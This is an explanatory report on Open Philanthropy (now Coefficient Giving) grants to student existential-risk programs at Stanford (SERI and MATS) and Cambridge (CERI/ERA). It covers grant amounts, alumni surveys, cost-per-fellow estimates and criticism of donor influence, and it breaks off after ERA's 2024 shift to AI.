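# Open Philanthropy grants to university existential-risk programs at Stanford, Cambridge and Harvard–MIT

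## Who gives the money and how its effect can be measured

From 2019 the US grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid for courses, student groups and research fellowships to bring young people into work on existential risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The funding has since come to focus mainly on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Three of the recipients were the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a program of courses, fellowships and events at Stanford University; the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) in England, whose research fellowship grew into a separate organisation, ERA; and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a Massachusetts charity that funds student groups at Harvard and MIT. Open Philanthropy calls such grants capacity building.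 They increase the number and skill of people working on global catastrophic risks, a wider class that includes any risk of severe harm to people worldwide.

Some former participants now do AI safety research, and others make grants. It is much harder to tell how many would be doing this work without the money.

### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), but *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) describes it as working mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history. It was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, partly because outsiders treated it and Good Ventures as the same organization while it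 was starting to advise other donors. It remains closely tied to Good Ventures. By the time of the name change, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025), whereas donors other than Good Ventures supplied a little over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025.

The capacity-building team is one of the organisation's three major teams working on AI risk. It gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and had 11 staff in early 2026, a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers, according to team member Asya Bergal in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026).

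### From application to payment

A grant starts when a staff member, the investigator, spots a possible recipient or when someone applies to an open call. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the investigator first checks with senior colleagues that the idea deserves attention, though applicants to open calls may skip this step. The investigation that follows typically lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator then writes up the case, and senior staff decide.

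When senior staff approve a grant, their decision is formally only a recommendation, which explains the phrase "Open Philanthropy recommended a grant". The company that employs most of the staff generally does not pay grants. It passes the recommendation to a body such as the Good Ventures Foundation, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust, which makes its own legal checks and sends the money. Good Ventures, for example, lists a $350,000 grant to CBAI as one that Open Philanthropy recommended. In practice, over 99.5% of the grants that senior staff approved went on to receive funding.

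By default, recipients do not have to submit formal written reports. The investigator usually asks for an update every six months or so, by telephone or through a form, and reviews progress more closely when a grant comes up for renewal. Some recipients abroad must file reports for legal reasons, but these go to the institution that pays the grant. Coefficient Giving's staff typically do not see the reports that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation collects, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. Most of what the funder knows about results therefore comes from private conversations and internal write-ups.

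A grant for a university program may also be listed under another organisation's name. Coefficient Giving funds only legal entities and pays only into accounts in their names. A new student program often has neither legal status nor its own account, but it can use a fiscal sponsor, a registered organisation that receives and manages money for projects that aren't legal entities. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that handles money and administration for university research groups, meets this kind of need, so a program's grant may appear under BERI's name.

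A program inside a university could use the university's own accounts, but grants to universities tend to take longer to arrive. In 2024 the median wait from formal approval to payment was 50 days for US universities, 76 for foreign universities and 22 for other US non-profits. Overheads seem a weaker reason to take the money outside the university, since the funder caps them at 10% of direct costs for universities and usually allows other organisations 15%.

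### Reading the grants database

Open Philanthropy kept one central database of grants until it was renamed Coefficient Giving. Each of its funds now has its own. Entries usually appear within a few months of the grant, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. Under the older rules, a backlog of pages or a recipient's wish to announce the grant first sometimes lengthened the delay. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* also allowed staff to put several related grants on one page under a single title, such as those for its fellowship for organisers of university groups. A few grants never appear at all, for reasons of safety, privacy or political sensitivity, and since 2023 most pages on grants to individuals have left out the person's name.

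The amount listed in an entry may differ from what the program spent. The funder and recipient can agree to change the budget after the award, sometimes through a formal amendment. If a grant is tied to a particular project, the recipient must also return any money it has not spent or committed by the end date, unless it gets an extension. If two versions of a record list different amounts, the change is therefore as likely to be a revision as a second grant.

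The entries mostly lack reasons for the grants. The funder's communications staff drafted the text, and the investigator checked it. Open Philanthropy's page on a $509,543 grant to CERI has two sentences, one stating that the money was for a summer research program for students and one stating that the grant came out of a call for applications. It doesn't include the number of students, the case for choosing this team over another, or the results of the program. Even these summaries stop in mid-2025. The funder has been fairly open about sharing less than it once did. In its early years it published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but it found that this "didn't scale well".

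### The case for paying for students

The funder's first reason is that relatively few people research global catastrophic risks or work full-time to prevent them, and the field attracts little philanthropic or institutional money, according to the fund description copied into Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism* entry. Bergal adds what people in the field call the multiplier argument, that someone who spends a short time persuading an equally talented friend to take up the work for life has nearly doubled the impact of a single career. The argument depends on how valuable the persuader's own work would have been in that time, and on how easily people change their career plans. Bergal thinks people change them quite readily, and that fairly simple programs can persuade them to.

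In July 2021 Open Philanthropy published an open call for outreach projects, guessing that age matters because young people have fewer commitments to give up. It sought camps, fellowships, seminars and similar programs for promising people aged 15 to 25, preferably ones where they would meet professionals from the field. It listed SERI's summer research program among those it already supported. A year later the team, then called Longtermist Effective Altruism Community Growth, had received 93 applications and given out more than $5 million, according to *AMA*, an "ask me anything" post by one of its members. The wording of the CERI entry matches this call.

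Two calls for applications replaced it in August 2024. Rose and Bergal announced one for work that builds capacity to deal with risks from transformative AI, meaning AI that would change civilisation as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The other, Coefficient Giving's *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism, and other topics*, covers courses, fellowships and conferences on a wider range of subjects.

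In its 2021 call, the funder described programs for young people as a sensitive area where participants could have bad experiences. Bergal lists other possible harms, such as misrepresenting the ideas to a broad public or giving influence to people who make the field worse, but thinks the good has probably outweighed the harm by a wide margin.

Coefficient Giving makes that judgement without a calculation for each grant. It finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis less illuminating when the final goal is as hard to observe as a lower chance of catastrophe, so it relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking. For student programs, the obvious intermediate goal is getting people to enter the field, and the funder has twice asked people who did so what brought them there.

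### The surveys of 2020 and 2023

The first survey ran from September to November 2020. Open Philanthropy and its advisers picked 242 people whose careers they thought especially valuable for the long-term future, and 217 of them answered, many spending about three hours on it. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Eli Rose reported how they divided credit for their expected impact on the world. Among 34 listed influences, organisations received 60 to 70% of the credit, books and other writing 20 to 30%, and groups and discussion platforms 10 to 20%. University groups received 65 to 75% of the credit that went to groups, and four of them (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) received 40 to 55%.

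University groups received at most about 15% of all credit in those figures. Yet the 2021 call cited the same survey as evidence that groups matter a great deal, because respondents who listed their few biggest influences in their own words mentioned groups more often than anything else. Both readings are fair, since many people met the ideas through a group and then gave more weight to what came afterwards.

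The survey is of little use for assessing these grants. The groups were effective altruism groups (student societies for people who want to do as much good as possible with their time and money), not paid research fellowships. Rose also thought that most of the influences the survey recorded dated from 2015 to 2018, before Open Philanthropy's grants to the three programs began.

The second survey, in 2023, is more relevant. It drew 329 answers from staff at AI companies and at policy, technical and capacity-building organisations, and from promising early-career people. Respondents each named the four most important influences on their path, without choosing from a list. Bergal reports that 60% named at least one program or organisation that the team was funding. University groups led with 25%, ahead of the careers charity 80,000 Hours with 20% and the Effective Altruism Global conferences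 with 12%. Six people, or 2%, named SERI MATS, the mentored research program that SERI had begun in 2021. The published table, whose smallest entries have five mentions, does not list CERI, ERA or CBAI, though "university group" may well include some of the societies that CBAI supports. The answers mainly reflect 2020 to 2022, when all of these programs were new or did not yet exist, so the low counts are weak evidence against them.

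Neither survey drew a random sample. Rose calls the 2020 data mostly "success stories", since people who drifted away or never started had almost no chance of being invited. Bergal says the team found respondents for the 2023 survey ad hoc, partly through capacity-building organisations themselves, and that getting a questionnaire from the funder may have made respondents more likely to think of the funder's own grantees. The team tries to correct for some of these biases when it uses the data.

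### What a program changes

The counterfactual effect of a program is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For example, a hypothetical fellowship has 20 places, and a few years later 12 of the fellows work in the field. The organisers can truthfully report a success rate of 60%. But if 8 of the 12 would have entered the field anyway, through a graduate degree or another fellowship, the program added four people. If it cost $600,000, it spent $50,000 for each fellow now in the field and $150,000 for each one it added.

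The 12 alumni in the field can be counted from a list, but the 8 who would have entered it anyway are a guess. If the guess is 11, the effect is one person, and if it is 5, the effect is seven. This method also misses people who would have entered the field anyway but did so sooner because of a program. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that a career grant from the funder and a fellowship elsewhere "jumpstarted my career", but that the move into the field would probably have happened anyway. Hazell counts as zero in the arithmetic above, which seems too low if the programs brought useful work forward by a year or two.

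Surveys of alumni usually make a program's effect look larger than it is. Much of the overstatement comes from selection at admission, because a program that picks the most able and committed applicants picks those most likely to enter the field without it. The results are skewed further when successful fellows are more likely to reply. If 11 of the 12 successful fellows answer a questionnaire but only 4 of the other 8 do, the success rate among respondents is 73%, while the rate among all fellows is 60%. The 2020 survey had little of this bias because nearly nine in ten people answered, but the choice of whom to invite was a problem. It is harder to correct for bias in respondents' own judgments of how much a program influenced them. They have to guess what they would have done without it, and they may feel grateful to the program or hope for another grant from whoever is asking. When each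 respondent names four influences, the same career can also be counted as a success for four organisations.

Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help measure a program's effect, and a lottery among equally good applicants would help more. Even then, rejected students might join a similar program that Open Philanthropy also funded, so the measured effect of any one program could be small even if the combined effect of all of them was large.

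### Dependence on one funder

Coefficient Giving expected to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures into AI grants in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by its staff. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Jack Lewars argues that it is unhealthy for one funder to be so dominant. Lewars says Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder, and that many of its grantees could not replace its money if it withdrew. One officer's uncertain judgement can therefore decide whether an organisation survives. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. A blind spot or a scandal at the funder would also harm everyone at once, and Lewars points to the damage from the collapse of the FTX Foundation, which was a much smaller part of the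 field.

Lewars advises donors and manages a fund, and admits the conflict of interest. In the essay, Lewars also concedes a serious objection, that the more funders act independently, the more likely it is that one will back a harmful project. To reduce this risk, Lewars proposes having a few large funders who share information.

Coefficient Giving accepts much of the objection. It sees "outsized benefits" in a diverse set of funders, and says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from a single source such as Good Ventures. It advises other donors, and has occasionally matched outside donations one to one to encourage grantees to seek more backers. These measures help organisations that can attract a second donor, which a new student program may struggle to do. They do less to reduce the concentration of judgement. The organisation that chose these programs also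 ran the surveys of the field, and two of the people whose careers Bergal presents as successes, Max Nadeau and Catherine Brewer, now work there as grantmakers.

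## Stanford: courses, summer fellowships and the MATS program

### A course and an initiative

Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist at Stanford, wanted a partner to teach a course on preventing human extinction. He emailed Paul Edwards, a historian who had worked on climate change and on the role of computers in nuclear war, and who had just accepted a job at the university. Edwards didn't know Luby but agreed at once, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020). They first taught "Preventing Human Extinction" in spring 2019, and a year later it had about 100 students. The course covers nuclear war, climate change, natural and engineered plagues, and uncontrollable AI.

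The course attracted more interest than its teachers had expected, and Open Philanthropy got in touch with Luby. In December 2019, according to Open Philanthropy, it recommended $250,000 to Stanford University so that the two teachers could add activities such as student research and a speaker series. The course would presumably have continued without the grant.

SERI followed on 15 May 2020, led by Luby and Edwards and based at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. Stanford's effective altruism group was a founding partner. The group's president, Kuhan Jeyapragasan, helped design the first summer program and later posted the announcement of CBAI, in Massachusetts, under the name kuhanj. Students did much of the early organising.

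### Grants to SERI

Open Philanthropy's grants for the course and SERI total about $3.0 million. Half of that came in a two-year award in January 2021, which also covered career development and support for faculty. Some of the fellowship money went through BERI. Good Ventures dates one of these payments, $210,000 for stipends, to May 2021, while Open Philanthropy later referred to it as support from March.

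| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Stanford University | $250,000 | Student research, speaker series | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2021 | SERI | $1,500,000 | Two years of fellowships, research, events and faculty support | Open Philanthropy |
| March or May 2021 | BERI | $210,000 | Stipends for summer fellows | Open Philanthropy |
| Undated | SERI | $9,931 | Copies of Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* for conference attendees | Good Ventures |
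| June 2022 | BERI | $400,000 | Summer fellowship | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | SERI | $630,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |

Open Philanthropy may have made no later grant to SERI. In November 2025 it still listed only two direct grants, the $1.5 million and the $630,000, although that list would leave out money sent through BERI or the university. SERI was still offering stipends in 2026, so it may have been spending the 2023 gift slowly or have found other donors.

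Early on, SERI had few donors besides Open Philanthropy. By June 2022 it had received $125,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, so Open Philanthropy's share of the known total was more than 90%. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, also recommended SERI to donors around 2021, but its recommendation was hardly independent of Open Philanthropy. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* credits Open Philanthropy with the expertise and background research behind the recommendation, and discloses that Open Philanthropy had made unrelated grants to Founders Pledge.

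### The summer fellowship

In the first summer, 2020, SERI offered undergraduates $7,500 each for a research project, and Open Philanthropy agreed to pay for 10 to 20 of them. Applicants had to find their own mentor and write a proposal. Jeyapragasan told The Stanford Daily that climate change was the most common subject of the proposals, and that others included nuclear policy and bioengineering.

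The program grew quickly once it moved online and accepted people from outside Stanford. About 70 people took part in 2021, when SERI ran it with researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. At the 2020 rate, the $210,000 grant would have covered only 28 stipends. If every participant received one, other money, perhaps from the January grant, must have paid for the rest.

In 2022 SERI moved the fellowship to Berkeley and accepted 33 of about 325 applicants, 12 in person and 21 remotely. In the Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Enabling Research in X-Risk*, an assistant organiser describes setting up an office there and flying the remote fellows in for a three-day retreat. If the whole $400,000 grant went to that summer's program, it came to about $12,000 per fellow, including the $7,500 stipend.

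The fellowship has since gone back to being a Stanford program, and by 2025 it was open only to Stanford students, according to Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI Summer Fellowship*. In 2026 it ran for 10 weeks and paid $8,000, and fellows had to work full-time on campus. Each fellow had a mentor (a faculty member, a postdoctoral researcher or someone from industry) who gave weekly advice, and had to produce a poster and a presentation. Projects could be technical, philosophical or about policy, on any of the course's four subjects. The Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), the part of the Freeman Spogli Institute that houses SERI, shows 164 active applications in its *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship*.

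Some of the fellows' work is public. The EA Forum lists posts connected with SERI from autumn 2021, including a four-part series on the computing power behind advanced AI, an essay on nuclear espionage and AI governance, and a study of whether people could disguise dangerous genetic sequences.

### Events, and SERI's work since 2024

SERI also ran reading groups, including ones on *The Precipice*, AI safety and, with students at Cambridge, biosecurity. Its first big conference was held online in April 2021 and drew more than 1,000 people. The speakers included Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, and Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START nuclear treaty.

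SERI has since come to look more like an ordinary academic centre. It has published proceedings of its 2023 and 2024 conferences and run a study of "cascading" risks, in which one disaster sets off others, according to its *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference*. It held one-day symposia in April 2025 and April 2026. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* (2026) lists two sessions on biodefence and two with AI in the title, plus others on weapons of mass destruction, energy and the environment, and public attitudes to risk. Russell and Gottemoeller spoke again. The 2026 symposium was also the first of the symposia to show student research, according to the invitation, *2026 Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium*.

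SERI has therefore continued to cover the broad range of risks that the course began with, even as its main funder's interest in student programs narrowed towards AI.

### What became of SERI's students

SERI doesn't seem to have published any figures on what its fellows, or the thousands of people who took the course or came to a conference, went on to do. Founders Pledge expected the results to be hard to measure. An undergraduate who becomes interested through SERI may not be in a position to have much effect for many years, and by then SERI will be one influence among several.

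The closest thing to outcome data comes from questionnaires that SERI, CERI and a similar Swiss program gave their 2022 fellows. At the start of the summer, the fellows estimated, on average, about an 80% chance that they would spend at least five years in work closely related to existential risk. The average had not measurably risen by the end of the summer. Only 50 of the 78 fellows completed the last questionnaire, and the organisers could match only 25 of those to answers from the start, so they could have missed a small change. The high starting average also left little room for an increase.

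Still, the result suggests that the fellowship mostly attracted people who had already made up their minds. It may have helped them in other ways. Fellows thought the most valuable parts were meeting people, learning to do research and becoming stronger candidates for academic jobs. Many said that without the fellowship they would have taken an unrelated internship or studied on their own.

### How MATS began

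SERI's best-known program, Machine Learning (ML) Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS), began as a small trial in autumn 2021. It focused on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend. The organisers were mainly interested in theory, which meant reasoning about the problem from first principles without running experiments. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger was the only mentor.

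The organisers asked discussion leaders on an introductory AI safety course to suggest promising participants, then interviewed them. SERI paid the chosen participants to spend 10 hours a week for six weeks working through Hubinger's reading list. At the end, each scholar wrote a post explaining and extending an existing piece of research that Hubinger had selected. The organisers expected 10 to 15 posts. Hubinger used the posts to decide who would go on to a two-month program of original research.

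Hubinger announced the trial with organisers ozhang and Victor W on 5 December 2021, in a post preserved in Longterm Wiki's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*. The next year, Kidd, Warlop and ozhang (2022) announced a second program with more mentors, including Beth Barnes and John Wentworth.

### Grants for MATS under SERI

MATS soon cost more than everything else SERI did. The MATS grants that name SERI total about $7.2 million, compared with $3.0 million for the course, fellowship and events. Almost none of this MATS money needed to pass through Stanford. BERI received just over half, and most of the rest went to AI Safety Support, an organisation that helps people enter the field. Conjecture, an AI company in London, received two smaller grants. The first paid for office space and operations in London, where a cohort that had started in Berkeley continued its work, according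 to Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022).

| Cohort | Recipient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (winter 2021–22) | BERI | $195,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Second (summer 2022) | BERI | $1,008,127 | Open Philanthropy |
| London extension (October 2022) | Conjecture | $457,380 | Open Philanthropy |
| Third (winter 2022–23) | BERI | $2,047,268 | Good Ventures |
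| Third (winter 2022–23) | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| Not specified (2023) | Conjecture | $245,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Fourth (summer 2023) | BERI | $428,942 | Open Philanthropy |
| Fourth (summer 2023) | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | Open Philanthropy |

Three of these amounts combine several grants. Open Philanthropy also changed the figure for the second cohort in January 2023.

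Open Philanthropy stopped naming SERI in its MATS grants in November 2023. The fifth program, held that winter, also ran under the name MATS alone, with 63 scholars and 20 mentors, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. The grant descriptions give no reason for the separation. It may have changed little in practice, since MATS already had its own organisers, worked in Berkeley and London, and received its money through other bodies.

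MATS now takes about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort, and about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, according to MATS. The initials now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security.

### The MATS alumni surveys

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, the four that the grants naming SERI paid for. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, published that September, reports that 49% of respondents described themselves as working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% as doing alignment research independently. Together that is 78%, or about 56 people.

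The response rate implies roughly 157 alumni. If none of the people who didn't reply were doing alignment work, the true share would be about 36%, and if all of them were, it would be about 90%. The true share is probably in the upper half of that range, but the survey isn't enough to determine it. Independent research is also a loose category, since it can mean anything from a funded project to time between jobs.

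Dividing $7.2 million by the 56 people known to be in the field gives a rough cost of about $128,000 per person. Using the largest possible number of people gives about $51,000. Counting money from other funders would raise both figures. Neither accounts for people who would have entered the field anyway.

MATS asked about this mostly in relation to publications. Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since the program, and 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. Because the 78% includes people who answered "possibly", it is a weak basis for an estimate. Smaller shares said MATS had brought their publication forward, 14% by one to six months and 10% by more than six months. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without MATS. If that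 is even partly true, this one case could matter more than most of the effects on publications.

Some respondents had doubts about the program's effect on them. One would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS and wasn't sure the change was for the better. Another thought a job in machine learning engineering would have taught them more engineering, and a third came away feeling out of place in the AI safety community. MATS also corrected the share of respondents working on AI capabilities (making AI more powerful) from 7% to 1.4%, because the first figure had wrongly included late replies and people outside the survey's scope. The share would be 4.1% if two eligible late replies were added back.

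In summer 2023 the MATS stipend was $4,800 a month, and 30% of alumni respondents said they would have attended without a stipend. MATS cut the hourly rate from $40 to $30 for the following program because of alumni feedback. Among respondents, 82% called their fellow scholars the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship.

A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies but provides little evidence about the SERI years, because most replies came from recent cohorts. Only 10 of the 106 people in the published table had last taken part in the summer 2023 program. MATS warns that the survey was opt-in and "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni", and treats the results as an upper bound.

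The analysis also has some internal inconsistencies. Its summary gives the share of respondents working at AI safety organisations as 50 to 80% or more, but the table shows 83 to 100% in every cohort. In the newest cohort, 94% supposedly work at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, which makes sense only if the categories overlap almost completely. The summary ranks connections and a stronger résumé above new skills as benefits of MATS, but respondents mentioned skills most often (32 times, against 30 for the résumé and 24 for connections). The 2024 survey has gaps too, but it is the better source.

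### Criticism of donor money on campus

In July 2023 the Washington Post reporter Nitasha Tiku used Stanford as the main example in an article about wealthy donors and AI risk, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Tiku reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing people to fight "rogue AI", and that student leaders could receive up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for group expenses. The article mentions $1.5 million in grants to Luby and Edwards but not MATS, which by then had received several times as much under SERI's name.

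Critics in the article object first that the money draws public attention to extinction and away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased algorithms deciding who gets a mortgage. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, said that "the conversation is just hijacked". Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, answered that those harms deserve a strong response too, and that they have the same root as the larger risks, because in both cases AI systems fail to behave as their makers intended. Levine added that the funder had chosen the larger risks partly because others were neglecting them as speculative.

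In a comment on Lizka's *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (2023), Aaron Gertler, also of Open Philanthropy, disputed the impression of scale. Gertler wrote that the half billion was a fair figure for eight years of spending on AI if it included broader work on effective altruism and existential risk, but that less than 5% of it, or under $25 million, had gone to student activities such as groups and courses. The $80,000 was for someone working full-time in an expensive city, and most organisers received far less. Gertler's example of a typical group had a yearly budget of about $7,500, mostly for food, books and a retreat.

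These corrections are fair, and they make the student spending look much smaller. It isn't clear whether research programs like MATS count towards the 5%. Gebru's complaint was about attention, which the figures don't measure. Gertler responded to it with an analogy, saying that worry about catastrophic sea-level rise doesn't distract people from today's extreme weather. Neither side offered evidence on whether attention to one kind of AI harm reduces attention to the other.

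Criticism also came from Edwards, who co-directed SERI and had accepted the grants. He noticed that online forums had become a kind of peer review for the field, in which authors revised their posts in response to comments but outside experts took no part. "There's a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out," he said. Gabriel Mukobi, the student who announced the Stanford AI Alignment group in 2022, had written that it would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to protect its reputation. The MATS survey partly supports Edwards, since the most common kind of publication among alumni was a post on LessWrong, one of those forums, though others had published conference and journal papers.

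Luby had rearranged the AI lessons in the extinction course to emphasize the imminent risks. Edwards still thought climate change was the bigger threat, but the release of ChatGPT had persuaded him that there should be room for AI safety. He said a postdoctoral fellow was about to teach alignment in the computer science department as "a regular Stanford class".

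## Cambridge, England: the CERI and ERA research fellowships

### From student project to separate organisation

Nandini Shiralkar, an engineering student at Trinity College, Cambridge, founded CERI in April 2021, during her first year. It started in her bedroom and had a team of 12 about a year later, according to the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Nandini Shiralkar*. In its first summer, CERI ran an online research fellowship for students from seven countries. In 2022, it used Open Philanthropy's money to hold a 10-week fellowship in Cambridge. More than 60% of that year's fellows were undergraduates.

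By then, CERI included several projects. Students ran some on their own, including an introductory course on existential risk, but the fellowship also needed full-time staff. In December 2022, Shiralkar moved the fellowship to a new non-profit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), and CERI went back to being a student group. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, became ERA's fiscal sponsor and helped run its operations.

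Shiralkar, posting as nandini, explained in *Announcing ERA* (2022) that CERI was renamed because people kept mixing up at least five groups with similar names (CHERI, CERI, SERI, BERI and LERI). One commenter preferred to keep "Cambridge" in the name for its prestige. Shiralkar replied that ERA might one day want to run a program elsewhere. The fellowships ERA has announced since have all been in Cambridge.

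### Grants to CERI and ERA

Open Philanthropy's grants to the two organisations total about $4.7 million, based on the latest known amounts. About half of that came in a single award in January 2025.

| Date | Recipient | Latest amount | Amount first published | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | CERI | $509,543 | Possibly about £550,000 | Summer fellowship | Open Philanthropy |
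| January 2023 | ERA | £661,720 ($822,620) | £815,760 ($1,014,116) | 2023 fellowship | Open Philanthropy |
| December 2023 | CERI | £24,551 ($31,263) | £39,270 ($50,006) | Student group expenses | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2024 | ERA | £809,000 | No revision known | 2024 fellowship on AI | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2025 | ERA | £1,876,458 (about $2.34 million) | No revision known | Two fellowships and a conference | Open Philanthropy |

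Open Philanthropy cut the 2023 fellowship grant by 19% and the student group's grant by 37%, without giving a reason. ERA probably spent less on the fellowship than it had budgeted and either returned the difference or never drew it. A change of plan is unlikely, because Open Philanthropy changed the fellowship figure in April 2025, about 20 months after the fellowship ended.

Good Ventures' *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* (2023) lists two amounts for the student-group grant because someone updated the text in September 2025 and left the original $50,006 in the amount field. For the 2024 fellowship, Open Philanthropy converted £809,000 to $832,814, while Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* (2024) lists $1,015,101. Open Philanthropy's figure is almost certainly a mistake, because it implies an exchange rate of $1.03 to the pound, far below the rate of about $1.25 in the neighbouring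 grants.

The 2022 grant may have been reduced too. An EA Forum entry on CERI, citing the grants database, put Open Philanthropy's support at nearly $750,000 by July 2022, well above the $509,543 now listed. The engineering department reported that CERI had secured £550,000 for that summer, or roughly $715,000 to $750,000 at early 2022 exchange rates. The forum entry's total of about $1,750,000 by December 2023 also fits, since it is close to $750,000 plus the first published amount for the 2023 fellowship. Still, Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have announced a revision.

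No grant to ERA from late 2025 or 2026 seems to be public. The January 2025 award was for two fellowships, and ERA has scheduled at least three since then, so another donor or an unpublished grant presumably paid for some of this work.

### The 2023 fellowship, step by step

For the summer of 2023, ERA received 631 applications from 556 people, some of whom applied in more than one subject. ERA used the application form to ask about motivation, reasoning and knowledge of the subject, and gave little weight to CVs. It told applicants to spend no more than two hours on the form. ERA acknowledged in its *Hiring Retrospective* (2023) that this was unrealistic, since the 17 fellows who answered a survey had spent 6.8 hours on average.

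Staff then interviewed 80 people for about half an hour each, using a fixed list of questions for each subject. They weighted the form and the interview five to three. ERA had planned for about 20 fellows but liked so many applicants that it added remote places and took 31, or 5% of applications.

ERA also considered asking applicants what they would do with their summer if rejected, but left the question out. Choosing people who had no good alternative might have increased the program's counterfactual effect, but it would have given applicants a reason to make their alternatives sound worse.

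Before the program began, each fellow refined a research proposal with a research manager, the ERA staff member responsible for that subject. The manager also helped find the fellow a mentor, usually a more senior researcher from outside ERA. During the eight weeks, the manager met the fellow weekly to discuss the project and career plans, while the mentor gave expert advice on the research. Fellows had to submit an abstract at the end of the first week, explaining how the project was supposed to reduce risk. They gave a presentation in week five, and in week eight they finished the work and presented it at a symposium.

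Fellows were paid £31,200 a year pro rata (nandini, *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence*, 2023), which comes to £4,800 for eight weeks. Those in Cambridge also got free accommodation, travel, and food at the office. Fellows' research subjects included climate tipping points, new AI architectures and catastrophic biological risk. Some fellows published their work, but Shiralkar told Trinity College that publication wasn't the main aim and described the program as "a hub for building a community among peers" (Trinity College, *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme*, 2023).

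ERA's own figure of 24 researchers coming to Cambridge is more plausible than Trinity College's statement that all 31 fellows came, because some of the fellowships were remote.

ERA put on 34 speaker events, beginning with a two-day workshop on the field's main ideas and methods for fellows who were new to it. Researchers from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk taught most of the workshop. Later speakers included Paul Edwards and Rose Gottemoeller, who had both taken part in SERI's work at Stanford. ERA invited critics of effective altruism as well as supporters, and told fellows that it had no official line on most questions.

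In the final survey, fellows gave an average rating of 8.4 out of 10 for what they had learned about the field, but only 7.1 for their gain in research skills. ERA attributed the lower score to a lack of training in methods, and said such training was hard to design for a group whose projects ranged from the theory of AI agents to treaties. Fellows with narrow projects got less out of the events than those with broad ones. Many complained about late notice, and one fellow gave the events 9 for quality and 2 for organisation. Most of the planned networking events didn't happen, partly because so many people were away in August. All of these scores measure fellows' satisfaction and don't show whether their research improved.

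### Cost per fellow

The revised grant of £661,720 works out to about £27,600 for each of the 24 fellows in Cambridge, or about £21,300 each across all 31 fellows. A place in Cambridge probably cost closer to the higher figure, since remote fellows needed no room, desk or travel. Using the amount first published, the range would be £26,300 to £34,000.

If all 31 fellows worked the full eight weeks, their salaries came to about £149,000, less than a quarter of the grant. Housing, food, the office, travel, seven research managers and the sponsor's services presumably took much of the rest. Dividing the grant by the number of fellows gives $27,000 to $34,000 each, a crude estimate that assumes the grant paid only for this one summer and no other donor contributed. The same method gives roughly $12,000 per fellow for Stanford's 2022 fellowship, but nearly two thirds of Stanford's fellows were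 remote.

### The turn to AI

In 2024 ERA dropped biosecurity, climate change and nuclear war from its program and renamed it the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship. It did this even though slightly less than half of the 2023 applications had been for AI safety or AI governance, which is the study of how institutions should control AI.

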